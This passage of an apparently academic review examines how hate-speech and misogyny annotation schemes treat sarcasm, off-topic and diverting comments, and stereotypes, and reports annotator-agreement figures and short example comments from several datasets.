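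Emoji and hashtags are easier to supply to annotators, since they are part of the comment. Under Pournaki and Olbrich's codebook, a clown emoji directed at someone counts towards antagonization, while capital letters and repeated punctuation don't decide the label. Some writers mark their sarcasm with a hashtag such as #sarcasm. In an older dataset that Oprea and Magdy re-examined, annotators saw such tweets with the hashtags removed and labelled 58% of them not sarcastic. Some of the writers may have been using the hashtag to talk about sarcasm, but in many cases it was probably the only clue. Researchers who remove hashtags and emoji when they clean their data may therefore be creating disagreement between annotators.

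### Sarcasm in defence of a group

People also use sarcasm to defend groups. Someone might answer the asylum comment with "Sure, the dentist who fled Aleppo is only here to steal your bike". The literal words accuse a refugee of theft, but the writer is mocking people who see refugees as criminals. *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness* (Cabrera, Lei and Ortega, 2025) gives a real example, which begins "It's not segregation if it's done for the 'right' reason". The paper describes the comment as mocking segregationist logic, but an annotator who read it literally could take it as a defence of segregation.

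Guidelines that warn annotators about hidden hate may make this error more common by leading them to treat sarcasm itself as a sign of hate. Language models can make the same mistake. Metin and Keküllüoğlu asked two older models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, to find hate speech. Of the 107 sarcastic entries that the annotators had judged not hateful, at least one model wrongly flagged 77, and both flagged 46. Many of these errors involved political comments and criticism.

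A rule to label intent helps annotators mark sarcastic attacks as hateful and sarcastic defences as not hateful, provided that the guidelines include examples of both. In the MeToo movement, for example, many women used the hashtag #NoWomanEver to describe harassment sarcastically, as if women enjoyed it. With Gautam and colleagues' separate labels, an annotator can record such a tweet as sarcastic, supportive of the movement and not hateful. If annotators had to choose one label from a single list, "sarcasm" would group the tweet with jokes at the movement's expense.

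Knowing whose side a writer is on doesn't settle whether the comment is hateful. One of Gautam and colleagues' examples of hate towards a group is a tweet defending a woman who reported abuse long after it happened. The writer tells men who ask why she waited that they would have doubted and harassed her anyway, and adds an insulting hashtag. The tweet supports the MeToo movement, but annotators also had to decide whether insulting men who doubt such women is an attack on men as a group.

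## Comments unrelated to the topic and comments that divert from it

The asylum dataset has a category called "unrelated". Suppose someone comments "What about our own homeless veterans?" on a story about an arson attack on an asylum hostel. One annotator might choose "unrelated" because the comment is about veterans. Another might choose "hateful" because they think the writer is telling people not to care about asylum seekers. A third might choose "neutral" because the comment insults nobody. The label set doesn't specify what a comment has to be unrelated to, or how to label a comment that changes the subject.

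### Four meanings of "unrelated"

An "unrelated" comment may have nothing to do with the article, the thread or the group the researchers are studying, or it may be impossible to classify. These meanings can conflict. For example, if people commenting on an article about a hostel have started arguing about housing, "My rent has doubled since 2020" is related to the thread but not to the article. An annotator who sees only the comment can't judge its relation to either.

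A comment can also be about the article or video but not about the group. Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, studied comments on 3,161 YouTube videos about LGBTQ+ issues from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Crowd workers labelled 3,750 comments as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant, based on their sentiment towards LGBTQ+ people. The guidelines give "Abortion is a sin!" as an example of an unrelated comment. But GPT-4o, which selected the videos, mistakenly included one in which a doctor who also directs trans care was interviewed about the Texas abortion ban. Under that video, the example would be on topic but still irrelevant to the question the workers were answering.

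Some schemes use the same label for off-topic comments and comments that can't be classified. In *Harassment on TikTok*, Razi, Chang and colleagues (2027) used GPT-4.1-mini to label about 66,000 comments on 190 videos tagged #harassment as supportive of, opposed to or neutral towards the perspective of the video's author. They instructed the model to choose "neutral" if a comment was ambiguous, asked for information, changed the subject, couldn't be classified with confidence or wasn't clearly written in English. A hostile comment in Spanish would therefore be labelled "neutral".

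### What collects in a residual category

Annotators use residual categories such as "unrelated" or "neutral" for difficult comments as well as irrelevant ones. If the label set has no "can't tell" option, an annotator who doesn't understand a comment still has to choose a label, and the residual ones seem safer than accusing the writer of hate.

An "unrelated" category can raise or lower agreement. Two annotators may both choose "unrelated" for a comment, one because it seems to be about football and the other because they can't follow it. This counts as agreement even though they understood the comment differently. But if one annotator uses "unrelated" for every doubtful comment and the other always guesses, their agreement will fall on the other categories too. The leftover subcategory in Tsou and colleagues' TED scheme also had low agreement.

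Agreement in the LGBTQ+ study was moderate, with a Fleiss's κ of 0.43 for the four labels and 0.49 after Pofcher and colleagues merged negative, neutral and irrelevant into "not hope speech" (hope speech is their term for supportive comments). Neither figure measures agreement on "irrelevant" specifically. For 11.3% of the comments, each of the three workers chose a different label, and the researchers excluded these comments from the majority labels.

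The researchers report that agreement was lower in pilot surveys, which offered only "positive" and "not positive", than with four options. Merging answers afterwards is different from asking people a two-way question, so this result is compatible with the higher κ after merging. Workers may have found it easier to recognise support when they had a separate option for irrelevant comments. The paper doesn't give the pilot scores, so the size of the difference is unknown.

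Mixed residual categories also make the percentages hard to interpret. The model annotator in the TikTok study labelled 48% of comments neutral, 36% supportive and 16% opposed. Razi and colleagues conclude that commenters are generally neutral about harassment, but the 48% also includes questions, changes of subject and comments in other languages. They checked the model against human labels on 100 comments and found a κ of 0.77. This suggests the model applied the categories much as a person would, but it doesn't show that people whose comments were labelled neutral had neutral opinions. They also measure polarization as the combined probability of support and opposition, so every comment in another language makes the discussion seem less polarized.

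The LGBTQ+ study has a similar problem. Its best classifier labelled 150,000 randomly chosen comments, and put about 77% in "irrelevant", 17% in "negative", 5% in "positive" and 2% in "neutral". The "irrelevant" category can include hateful comments, such as racist remarks that don't mention LGBTQ+ people. To compare the channels, Pofcher and colleagues calculated positive comments as a share of positive and negative ones, which came to 22% overall. If one in twenty of the "irrelevant" comments was a hostile change of subject and belonged in "negative", the positive share would fall to 19%.

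### Relevance as a separate question

Someone might write "Women drivers are a menace, every one of them" under a story about an asylum hostel. The comment is unrelated to asylum, and it demeans women. If annotators can choose only one label, they could defend either "unrelated" or "hateful".

A rule about which category takes priority would produce agreement on comments that are both hateful and unrelated. But if "hateful" took priority, the "unrelated" category would no longer measure how often people go off topic, and if "unrelated" did, a classifier trained on the labels would learn to ignore some open hate. Asking about relevance and hate in separate questions avoids having to choose.

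Moderators at the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* labelled reader comments for the dataset described in *One Million Posts* (Schabus, Skowron and Trapp, 2017). For each comment, they answered separate yes-or-no questions about whether it was off-topic, inappropriate or discriminating, among other things. "Off-topic" meant that a comment strayed too far from the subject of the article. A racist comment under a skiing report could therefore be both off-topic and discriminating.

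Three professional moderators labelled the same 160 posts and discussed their disagreements to settle on common definitions. They then independently labelled 1,000 randomly selected posts. Cohen's κ was between 0.3 and 0.6 across the categories, so even after this discussion they didn't reach Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67 on "off-topic". The words "too far" may be part of the reason, because two people can agree on what a post is about but disagree on how much digression to allow.

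Relevance is sometimes easier to judge. Gautam and colleagues' experts agreed closely on whether tweets were relevant to the MeToo movement. That is probably easier to decide than whether a post has strayed too far from an article, but differences in the annotators and the material may also have contributed to the closer agreement.

In the *Der Standard* dataset, 580 of the 3,599 posts with labels for every category were off-topic (16%), and 282 were discriminating (8%). These percentages don't describe the newspaper's forum as a whole, because 2,599 of the posts came from ten articles where moderators had blocked an unusually high share of comments. Schabus and colleagues chose those articles to find more examples of undesirable posts. A single moderator labelled each of these 2,599 posts.

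The researchers also trained classifiers to predict the labels from the text of each post. The method with the best balance of precision and recall for "off-topic" found about half of the off-topic posts, but only 23% of the posts it flagged were off-topic. Whether a post is off-topic depends on the article it responds to, so a classifier given only the post has to infer what the article was about.

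### Diversion is not irrelevance

A diversion moves the discussion away from an issue, but it depends on that issue for its effect. People could respond to the hostel story in several ways that shift attention from the attack:

- "What about the crimes they commit?" turns to the faults of the people under attack.
- "The real victims are the families living next door" changes the victim.
- "Nobody would have been hurt if they'd stayed at home" denies the arsonist's responsibility.

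Comments that divert from the topic make sense only as responses to the story. An unrelated comment, such as "Does anyone know last night's score?", would make as much sense under a report on interest rates as under the original story. As a rough test, annotators could ask whether a comment would lose its point under a different story. If it would, it isn't simply irrelevant, even if it never mentions the original topic.

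The guidelines in *Hope vs. Hate* separate diversion from irrelevance. They list six kinds of comment that are not hope speech, including comments that are unrelated to LGBTQ+ issues and comments that divert to unrelated topics and so make LGBTQ+ issues seem less important. In the example of diversion, the writer supports same-sex marriage but asks whether people should worry about world hunger first. However, the list doesn't specify which kinds are negative, neutral or irrelevant. A worker could label the hunger comment irrelevant because of its subject, negative because it belittles the issue, or neutral because it seems both supportive and belittling. A worker who focused on the support for same-sex marriage could even choose "positive".

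Praise for one group can also shift attention from another. The study's classifier labelled one comment as positive although it supported a different group from the one the classifier was meant to track. The comment offered "power and respect" to an athlete and "all other biologically female athletes", and Pofcher and colleagues interpret it as opposition to transgender people in sport.

A change of subject can also be fair. If the hostel story were about how a council divides its housing budget, asking about homeless veterans would be reasonable. Guidelines that treat every "what about" as hostile would mislabel that question. If the guidelines count only deliberate diversions, annotators have to guess the writer's motive, which is no easier than it is for sarcasm.

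### "Derailing" in misogyny datasets

Several datasets on misogyny (hatred of or prejudice against women) have a category for diversion, called "derailing". One of the best documented comes from Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI), a series of competitions in which research teams build classifiers for the same data. The *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* defines derailing as "to justify woman abuse, rejecting male responsibility", and adds an attempt to disrupt a conversation and redirect it to something more comfortable for men. ODESIA's *Misogynistic behavior and target classification* gives the same wording for an earlier AMI competition in Spanish and English.

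The semicolon leaves it unclear whether a tweet must do both. *Let-Mi* (Mulki and Ghanem, 2021), a dataset of Arabic tweets, seems to require both, since its definition describes tweets that justify abuse of women and reject male responsibility "with an attempt to disrupt the conversation". *Divided by discipline* (2024), a review of research on online sexism, instead summarises derailing as shifting blame away from men or disrupting conversations, so either is enough.

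Which comments belong in the category depends on whether a definition requires a comment to both divert a conversation about abuse and justify the abuse, or accepts either feature alone. "Men get harassed too" diverts a conversation about harassment of women but doesn't justify anything, so it counts only if either feature is enough. The same is true of the AMI example, which claims that a woman in a tiny skirt is "asking for it", because it justifies abuse but stays on the subject. Many people would call it victim blaming, which is a separate category in *Multi-label Categorization of Accounts of Sexism using a Neural Framework* (2019) and in *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025), a study of sexist comments on the programming site GitHub.

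Even descriptions of the same dataset can differ. Mulki and Ghanem later combined *Let-Mi* with new tweets for a competition on Arabic misogyny. In their overview, *ArMI at FIRE 2021*, the task description includes only justifying abuse, while the annotation guidelines also include disrupting the conversation. A team that read only the task description would build a classifier for a different category from the one annotators had in mind.

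Derailing is rare in all these datasets. The table gives figures for the AMI training data and for *Let-Mi*.

| Dataset | Misogynous tweets | Derailing | Agreement on the type of misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI 2018, English | 1,785 | 92 (5%) | 0.45 |
| AMI 2018, Italian | 1,828 | 24 (1%) | 0.68 |
| *Let-Mi* | 3,162 | 59 (2%) | 0.83 |

The agreement scores cover all the categories together, with none reported for derailing alone. They also aren't directly comparable, because the AMI overview doesn't name its measure and the *Let-Mi* figure is an α that also covers tweets with no misogyny. In the AMI data, agreement on whether a tweet was misogynous at all was much higher than agreement on its category, at 0.81 for English and 0.96 for Italian. The organisers attribute the gap to overlap between the categories, which makes choosing between them very subjective.

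The high α for *Let-Mi* does not rule out very poor agreement on derailing, because only 59 of the dataset's 6,550 tweets (including those without misogyny) are labelled as derailing. If the three annotators had split two to one on all 59 instead of agreeing on all of them, the overall α would be only about 0.01 lower.

The few disagreements that Mulki and Ghanem print suggest that annotators had some trouble separating derailing from threats of violence. The tweets were replies to female Lebanese journalists who covered the protests of October 2019. One tells a journalist to come to the protests because she seems to want a slap. Two women labelled it as a threat of violence, and a man labelled it as derailing. For a tweet wishing someone another beating, one of the women chose derailing and the other two annotators chose violence. Mulki and Ghanem attribute such differences to gender and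 sense of humour. The definitions may be partly responsible too, because suggesting that a woman wants to be slapped both threatens her and justifies the slap, and the annotators could choose only one label.

The organisers of the next Italian competition dropped the separate types of misogyny and asked only whether a tweet was misogynous and, if so, whether it was aggressive (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020, *AMI @ EVALITA2020*). They added "negation of male responsibility" to the definition of misogyny and justifying an aggressive act against women to the definition of aggression. Neither definition includes changing the subject, so researchers can't use the new labels to study diversion. Fersini and colleagues don't explain the change, although the small number of derailing tweets and the overlap between categories would both have been good reasons to merge the types.

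### The same comment in different schemes

The comment "Men get harassed too", posted under a video in which a woman describes being followed home, could receive opposite labels in different studies. The AMI scheme counts derailing as misogynous, so the comment would qualify if redirecting the conversation is enough to count as derailing. The TikTok study's instructions classify comments that change the subject as "neutral".

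The TikTok labels record stance towards the video's creator, not hate, so "neutral" does not mean harmless. The instructions also put comments that dismiss or mock the creator's perspective under "oppose", so the label for "Men get harassed too" depends on whether the model annotator classifies it as dismissive or merely off topic. Anyone who combined the two datasets and treated "neutral" as "not hostile" would still train a classifier to treat the same sentence as both misogynous and harmless.

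The AMI scheme also has no label for a harmless diversion. Under it, derailing is a type of misogyny, so an annotator who thinks a writer has changed the subject without prejudice against women has to label the tweet "not misogynous".

The Contextual Abuse Dataset, a collection of about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments, has no category for diversion. *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) uses "animosity" for implicit abuse of a group, including comments that undermine the group's experiences, such as "I dont think black people face any discrimination". A "what about" reply could fit this category if it belittles what happened to a group, but not if it only changes the subject. This standard seems easier to defend than treating every diversion as abuse, but annotators still have to decide when a comparison becomes belittling.

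### Recording whether the thread mattered

Annotators can't recognise most diversions without knowing what came before. "What about the veterans?" could be a hostile reply to a story about refugees or a helpful reminder in a thread about a memorial service. Vidgen and colleagues had annotators read Reddit conversations in order and record whether they needed earlier entries to choose each abusive label. Annotators marked "Current" if the entry was enough on its own and "Previous" if it wasn't.

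Annotators needed the thread for roughly 25% to 32% of labels, depending on whether the abuse was directed at an identity, an affiliation (such as a political party) or a person. Sometimes the thread showed whom "they" referred to. In other cases, it showed that a commenter was endorsing someone else's abuse. For example, "Go do it!" seems harmless until the reader sees that the previous commenter wanted to shoot members of a group.

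The flag lets researchers measure what a classifier misses without the thread. BERT, an older language model that received only the text of each entry, found 60% of identity-directed abuse that annotators could identify from the entry alone, but only 25% where they had needed the thread. Entries that need context may also be subtler in other ways, so the missing thread may not explain the whole gap.

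Neutral entries, which make up about 80% of the data, have no context flag. The dataset therefore doesn't record how often annotators judged an apparently abusive entry harmless because of the thread. Flagging neutral entries too would be useful in a study of diversion, since a change of subject can turn out to be reasonable when read in its thread.

Showing annotators the thread doesn't guarantee agreement. Fleiss's κ was 0.58 overall but only 0.27 for "counter speech", which covers replies that challenge someone else's abuse. Every counter speech label depends on earlier entries, so an annotator who misses the original abuse will probably miss the replies to it. The category was also rare, at 0.8% of labels, and Vidgen and colleagues note that annotators had little practice with it.

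### Replacing "unrelated" with two questions

The asylum dataset could replace its "unrelated" category with two questions. This is an illustration, not a tested remedy. Annotators would see the article and the earlier comments, and would answer both questions for every comment:

1. How does the comment relate to asylum? It is about asylum, it moves the discussion from asylum to something else, it has no connection with asylum, or the annotator can't tell.
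2. Does the comment attack or demean any group of people? Yes, no, or can't tell.

The guidelines would also state that "moves the discussion" applies when a comment responds to a point about asylum by raising another issue, whatever the writer's motive. This would include a comment that responds to an attack on asylum seekers by raising the asylum seekers' faults. The table compares the two schemes on comments under the hostel story.

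| Comment | Defensible labels in the original list | Relation to asylum | Attacks a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does anyone know last night's score?" | Unrelated | No connection | No |
| "Women drivers are a menace, every one of them" | Unrelated, hateful | No connection | Yes |
| "What about our own homeless veterans?" | Unrelated, neutral, hateful | Moves the discussion | No |
| "What about the crimes these animals commit?" | Unrelated, hateful | Moves the discussion | Yes |
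| "Exactly what he said" (in reply to a deleted comment) | Unrelated, neutral | Can't tell | Can't tell |

The researcher could still count irrelevant comments by selecting those with no connection to asylum. The count would no longer include comments that annotators couldn't understand, and hateful comments about other groups would be easy to find. A moderator who considers diversions harmful could select them without labelling all of them hateful.

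Annotators might still disagree about whether the veterans comment demeans asylum seekers by implying that they deserve less sympathy, and the guidelines would need a rule on that. They may also disagree about when a discussion of asylum costs has changed topic. The second question would take extra time to answer, and the "can't tell" options could become new residual categories if annotators used them too freely.

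Any test of the change would need a sample with many comments that divert from the topic. If these were as rare as derailing is in the misogyny datasets, 100 hateful comments would include only about one to five.

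## Stereotyping and generalisation

Stereotyping means attributing a fixed trait to people because they belong to a group. One reply to the hostel story, "What about the crimes they commit?", changes the subject but also stereotypes asylum seekers as criminals. The sarcastic asylum comment relies on the same stereotype without mentioning crime. Because stereotypes often appear with diversion, sarcasm or open hatred, annotators need to know what counts as a stereotype and whether to record it when another label also fits.

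### Choices inside the definition

In *An Italian Twitter Corpus of Hate Speech against Immigrants*, Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues (2018) present a dataset of 6,009 tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. They count a tweet as containing a stereotype if it refers, explicitly or implicitly, to "(mostly untrue) beliefs" about the group. One tweet with this label warns someone that "they", presumably politicians, might even take that person's car to put migrants in it. The researchers found the stereotype in the assumption that politicians put migrants' needs before those of Italians. But the tweet attributes no trait to migrants, so an annotator looking for one could reasonably decide that it contains no stereotype.

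The words "mostly untrue" may also leave annotators unsure whether they have to check the facts. "Men are taller than women" generalises about two groups, but few people would call it a stereotype. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, asked crowd workers to make sexist sentences harmless with as few changes as possible. One sample edit changes a claim that women are usually less smart than men into a claim that they are usually less tall. Both claims have the same form, so the difference lies in what people accept as true or harmless.

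The original sentence in that example is sexist despite the word "usually", so a hedge doesn't necessarily excuse a generalisation. "Many" is harder to judge. "Many asylum seekers commit crimes" could be literally true of any large group, but readers may still take it as a claim about what asylum seekers are like. Guidelines could treat "many" like "all" when the writer uses group membership to explain behaviour, as in "Many of them steal, it's how they're raised", but not in sentences like "Many of them are still waiting for a decision". Annotators would still have to guess about the sentence on crime, because it doesn't explain the behaviour.

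Some definitions cover only negative traits. *Hate Speech Annotation* (Poletto, Stranisci and colleagues, 2017), which describes the first version of the Italian dataset, lists the stereotypes found there, which portrayed the groups as invaders, freeloaders or criminals, or as dirty, sexist, undemocratic or violent. Research on sexism is broader, because psychologists also study "benevolent" sexism, such as the idea that women are pure and need men's protection.

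People seem less ready to recognise flattering stereotypes. Samory and colleagues took 764 statements from psychological questionnaires and had five crowd workers judge whether each was sexist. The majority judgement matched the questionnaires' classification for 743 statements, and most of the 21 exceptions were benevolent sexism or sexism against men. Workers also relabelled 678 tweets from an older collection of benevolent sexism, and only 183 (27%) still counted as sexist. Samory and colleagues conclude that the older labels were often wrong, but some of the tweets may have lost the label because the new annotators took the praise at face value.

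### One mild sentence under five definitions

Someone might write, "Women are just naturally better with small children than men are." The generalisation is flattering to women, and nothing suggests that the writer wants to hurt anyone.

In the Discord dataset, Fillies et al. define negative stereotyping as "Generalizations in which hurtful intent is a central motivator". Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues (2025), in *BiaSWE*, a dataset of posts from a Swedish forum, make "stereotype" one of five categories of misogyny. They define misogyny broadly, so that it can be unintentional and includes celebrating traditional gender roles. Samory and colleagues have a category for stereotypes and comparisons, which covers claims about how men and women differ. In *Latent Hatred*, the corresponding category covers posts that associate a protected group with negative attributes such as crime or terrorism.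 The last row of the table applies the Italian definition to women, although the dataset doesn't cover them.

| Definition | Is hurtful intent required? | Must the trait be negative? | Likely label for the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillies et al. | Yes | Yes | Not hateful |
| Kukk and colleagues | No | No | Misogynistic, stereotype |
| Samory and colleagues | No | No | Sexist |
| *Latent Hatred* | Not specified | Yes | Not a stereotype |
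| Sanguinetti and colleagues | No | Not specified | Stereotype, not hate speech |

Five teams could read the sentence in the same way and still give it different labels. A small change in wording can also change the label. "Women should stay at home with small children" is a claim about how women ought to behave, so Samory and colleagues would put it under "behavioral expectations". "Men are useless with small children" makes much the same comparison as the original, but the trait is now negative. Under the Discord definition, its label would depend on whether the annotator thought the writer was joking or trying to hurt.

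The Swedish result is less certain than it appears in the table. The experts who labelled the posts had to decide first whether a post contained hate speech, and a "no" ended the task. An expert who found the sentence about children old-fashioned but not hateful would not reach the question about misogyny. The experts therefore applied the broad definition only to posts they had already judged to be hate speech, which is a narrower test.

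### Agreement on stereotypes, hate and irony

The Italian researchers asked about each feature separately, so an annotator could mark a tweet as a stereotype, hate speech, both or neither. Pairs of expert annotators labelled the first 1,828 tweets. After the researchers revised the guidelines, experts labelled 1,327 more, and crowd workers labelled another 2,855.

| Label | First round, experts (κ) | Larger dataset, experts (κ) | Crowd workers (α) |
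|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Stereotype | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Irony | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Offensiveness | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Every score is well below 0.67. In the first round, κ was almost the same for stereotypes and irony, but annotators disagreed about stereotypes much more often. In the final labels, 29% of tweets contained stereotypes, 16% hate speech and 11% irony. If the annotators used each label about that often, they disagreed about stereotypes on roughly 23 tweets in a hundred, about twice as many as for hate speech (about 12) or irony (about 11).

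The revised guidelines did not visibly improve agreement on stereotypes. The comparison is rough, though, because the experts' later scores seem to include the earlier tweets, and because the researchers found the new tweets by searching for words, such as "invasion", that often appear in hateful tweets.

The crowd workers' scores should also be read with caution. Sanguinetti and colleagues used test questions to remove unreliable workers, but checked only the answers on hate speech. Someone who ignored the definition of a stereotype could pass, which may be one reason agreement was so much lower on stereotypes than on hate. Five people also did more than 90% of the work, and some of their feedback suggested they hadn't read the guidelines properly.

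*HaSpeeDe 2 @ EVALITA2020* (Sanguinetti, Comandini and colleagues, 2020) describes a later Italian competition that also treated stereotyping and hate as independent. In its published examples, a tweet demanding that migrant rescue ships be sunk is labelled hateful but not stereotyping, while the reverse is true of a tweet claiming official confirmation that migrants come to Italy to live at others' expense. For the new tweets, crowd workers supplied the hate labels and the organisers supplied the stereotype labels, so some of the difference between the two labels may come from who assigned them.

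### Agreeing on a stereotype but not on which one

*Subjectivity in Stereotypes Against Migrants in Italian* (Lo, Stranisci and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,022 texts from that competition that already had the stereotype label. Five annotators marked the words that conveyed a stereotype and restated it as a simple sentence, such as "migrants are privileged". Three of them then independently sorted the 248 most common restatements into ten categories of their own.

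All three created a category called "dangerous", but put different things in it. One included bringing diseases, and another included stealing and cheating, which the other two put under "criminal". For "they are nomads", one chose "privileged", another "different from us" and the third "invader". Some variation was inevitable, since the researchers deliberately gave few instructions. But the example shows that "nomads" has no single obvious meaning as a trait, and a fixed list of stereotypes would need a rule for it.

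The study can't show whether people agree that a text contains a stereotype, because every text had that label from the start. Lo and colleagues also describe the dataset from DETESTS-Dis, a 2024 competition on racial stereotypes in Spanish, as the only earlier one on stereotypes about people's origins to take this subjectivity into account. The competition's organisers released the labels of three annotators.

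### Stereotypes as one option in a list

Other datasets make stereotyping one of several alternative labels. *Latent Hatred* divides implicit hate into six types: white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority language, irony, threats, and a combined type for stereotypes and misinformation. According to the paper, these types can overlap. The sarcastic asylum comment, for example, combines irony and stereotyping.

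Crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time on these types. The researchers then trained three research assistants on seven small batches and discussed the disagreements after each. Fleiss's κ was 0.61 on the next 150 tweets and 0.55 in a second check halfway through the main work. Both scores are low for people with so much practice, although the researchers describe agreement as consistent. Between the checks, each assistant worked alone on a separate share of the tweets. Of 4,909 tweets that most crowd workers had called implicit hate, 756 were dropped because the assistants judged them not hateful.

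Combining stereotypes and misinformation in one category means annotators don't have to tell them apart, which Nath and colleagues' annotators also found difficult. But the category then includes both Holocaust denial and a remark about crime in Chicago, and the label can't show whether a tweet contains a stereotype or misinformation.

*Latent Hatred* partly makes up for the forced choice with a second layer of labels. For each hateful tweet, two annotators named the target and wrote out what the tweet implied, in a form such as "immigrants are..." or "immigrants do...". If one annotator labelled the asylum comment "irony" and another chose "stereotype", both might still write "asylum seekers commit crimes". A researcher could then see that both annotators had understood the comment the same way.

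Fillies et al. use two categories that are even more alike, "equation" and "negative stereotyping". "Equation" covers associating people or groups with negative characteristics, which is also what most people mean by a negative stereotype. Their example of negative stereotyping, "All blondes are stupid", would fit either category. Annotators used "negative stereotyping" for 768 messages and "equation" for 124. The researchers divided the messages among five annotators, who discussed only the unclear ones together, so there is no measure of how consistently they separated the two categories. Participants using the Maltese scheme also had trouble telling apart options such as "generalisation" and "stereotyping".

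Kukk and colleagues' experts could also choose only one category. They all agreed on whether a post was misogynistic for 346 of 450 posts (77%). At least two experts gave a category to 185 posts, and they all chose the same one for only 93 of these (50%). A post claiming that feminists are hysterical could be both a stereotype and anti-feminist, so some of these disagreements may have been about which feature mattered more.

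### What a comment claims and how it is worded

Samory and colleagues asked workers to judge the content of a message, meaning the opinion it expressed, and then its phrasing. Hate speech labels often combine the two. "Women are inferior to men" is sexist in content but civil in phrasing, while an insult such as "basic bitch" is sexist in phrasing but expresses no particular opinion about women. Separate judgements let annotators record that a stereotype is politely worded without having to call it harmless.

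The four content categories came from psychological questionnaires, which researchers had already tested as measures of sexist attitudes:

- Behavioral expectations are claims about how women or men should behave.
- Stereotypes and comparisons are claims about how they differ.
- Endorsement of inequality means accepting that inequality exists and defending it.
- The last category covers denying that inequality exists or rejecting feminism.

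κ was 0.62 for content and 0.82 for phrasing. Both are Randolph's κ, so they aren't comparable with the Italian scores. Most of the tweets were also civil, which probably made phrasing easier to agree on. Still, the gap makes sense, because an insult is visible in the words and an opinion often isn't.

In an earlier test, five workers sorted 91 sexist questionnaire statements into the four content categories. At least three workers chose the same category for 78 statements, and their choice matched the researchers' for 63 of those. Workers recognised nearly all the stereotypes, but they also labelled as stereotypes many statements that the researchers had classified as denying inequality or rejecting feminism. This is understandable, because a statement can fit more than one category. For example, one statement classified as rejecting feminism claims that many women seek special favours while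 pretending to ask for equality. It rejects a feminist demand by generalising about women.

### Disputes that remain after training

*MISO-BR* (Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti, 2026) reports much higher agreement for Brazilian Portuguese. Three non-specialist annotators attended an orientation session on misogyny and sexism and followed a written guide with examples and a flowchart. They labelled 816 texts as misogynistic or not, with a Fleiss's κ of 0.79. They all agreed on 687 texts and split two to one on the other 129 (16%).

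The score is higher because about half the texts in the sample were misogynistic. A language model had also filtered out 259 of the 614 posts collected from X as neutral. Nobody checked the discarded posts, which may have included some of the subtlest misogyny.

Passos and colleagues found that the 129 disputed texts clustered around three kinds of language, and each needs a different rule.

Someone who quotes a misogynistic remark may be endorsing it, reporting it or condemning it, and researchers have labelled such quotations differently. Muti and colleagues counted an insult in reported speech even if the tweet rejected it. Poletto and colleagues applied the stereotype label to tweets containing news headlines that implicitly endorsed a stereotype or helped to spread it, such as one saying that Rome is bankrupt but gives 12 million to Roma. EVALITA, an Italian series of language-technology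 contests, ran a competition on gender stereotypes in which four annotators judged whether a text "reflects or refers to" a stereotype. "Refers to" could include a text that mentions a stereotype in order to attack it. That wording should make quotations easier to label, but the label would then record only that a stereotype is present, not whether the writer believes it. The organisers combine the four answers into a score between 0 and 1 (EVALITA, *Task definition*), which preserves disagreement that a majority vote would hide.

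Annotators disagreed about "Que mulher besta!!" (roughly, "What a stupid woman!!"). The writer may think that this particular woman is stupid, or that she is stupid because she is a woman. A rule could require a sign in the text, such as "typical woman", that gender is the reason for the insult. Agreement would probably rise, but the rule would miss words like "hysterical", which people often use to dismiss women without mentioning gender.

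**Ironic stereotypes.** "Of course she crashed, she's a woman" could be a sexist joke or could be mocking sexists, and the intent is especially unclear under a story about a racing champion. A rule to label the intended meaning has the same limits here as it does for mocking support.

Passos and colleagues' annotators had particular trouble with writers who anticipated an accusation of misogyny, for example by dismissing anyone who would make it. Samory and colleagues found in a pilot that the words "call me sexist, but" made workers more likely to assume that the rest of a tweet was sexist. They removed the phrase before the main labelling, which stopped workers from relying on it but also removed evidence of how the writer expected readers to understand the remark.

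Passos and colleagues kept the disputed texts, used the majority label and recorded which labels were unanimous. If they had kept only the unanimous texts, the misogynistic examples would have been more explicit.

### Should stereotyping count as hate?

On a broad view, attributing a trait to a protected group is hateful even when the writer does it politely. Sanguinetti and colleagues attribute roughly this position to Warner and Hirschberg, who published an early study of hate speech detection in 2012. Sanguinetti and colleagues take a narrower view, in which a stereotype counts as hate speech only if the message also spreads, incites or justifies hatred or violence, or aims to dehumanise, delegitimise, hurt or intimidate the group.

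The best argument for the broad definition is that hate speech often relies on stereotypes. In the first Italian round, 81% of hateful tweets contained one. Under a narrow definition, someone who avoids threats and slurs can also repeatedly claim that migrants are criminals without any of those comments counting as hateful. If the definition requires hurtful intent, annotators have to guess at a motive that the writer can deny.

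Supporters of the narrow view can point out that only about 45% of the tweets with a stereotype in that round were hateful. If every stereotype had counted as hate, the share of hateful tweets would have doubled from 16% to 32%, and the category would have included both calls for violence and complaints about public spending. If flattering stereotypes counted too, it would also cover the sentence about women and small children, which few moderators would want to remove. Kukk and colleagues describe the same trade-off for misogyny, where a wide definition may cover too much and a strict one may miss subtler forms.

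Neither a broad nor a narrow category guarantees higher agreement. With a broad category, annotators don't have to judge intent, but they have to label many implied and mild cases. In the first Italian round, people disagreed about stereotypes twice as often as about hate. A narrow category contains fewer comments, so each disagreement lowers κ more. None of these studies tested both definitions on the same comments.

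Labelling stereotypes and hate separately, as the Italian researchers did, lets a platform or researcher choose between the two views later. This works only if annotators can tell a stereotype from a hateful stereotype, and the published examples suggest that this is difficult. Sanguinetti and colleagues use a tweet claiming that migrants "can only show off their laziness" to illustrate the mildest degree of hate speech. In the later competition, the tweet claiming that migrants come to Italy to live at others' expense is labelled as not hate speech. The labels may differ because the first tweet adds that people are fed up, but an annotator would need a written rule to know that this matters.

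## Disagreement that comes from the annotators

Even with a written rule on stereotypes, two annotators could give the sarcastic asylum comment different labels. One may miss the sarcasm, have personal experience of the accusation, or click the wrong button. Researchers who want to raise agreement by rewriting a definition need to know how much of the disagreement comes from the definition.

### Four causes of the same split

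| Cause | How it could divide annotators on the asylum comment | What better wording can do |
|---|---|---|
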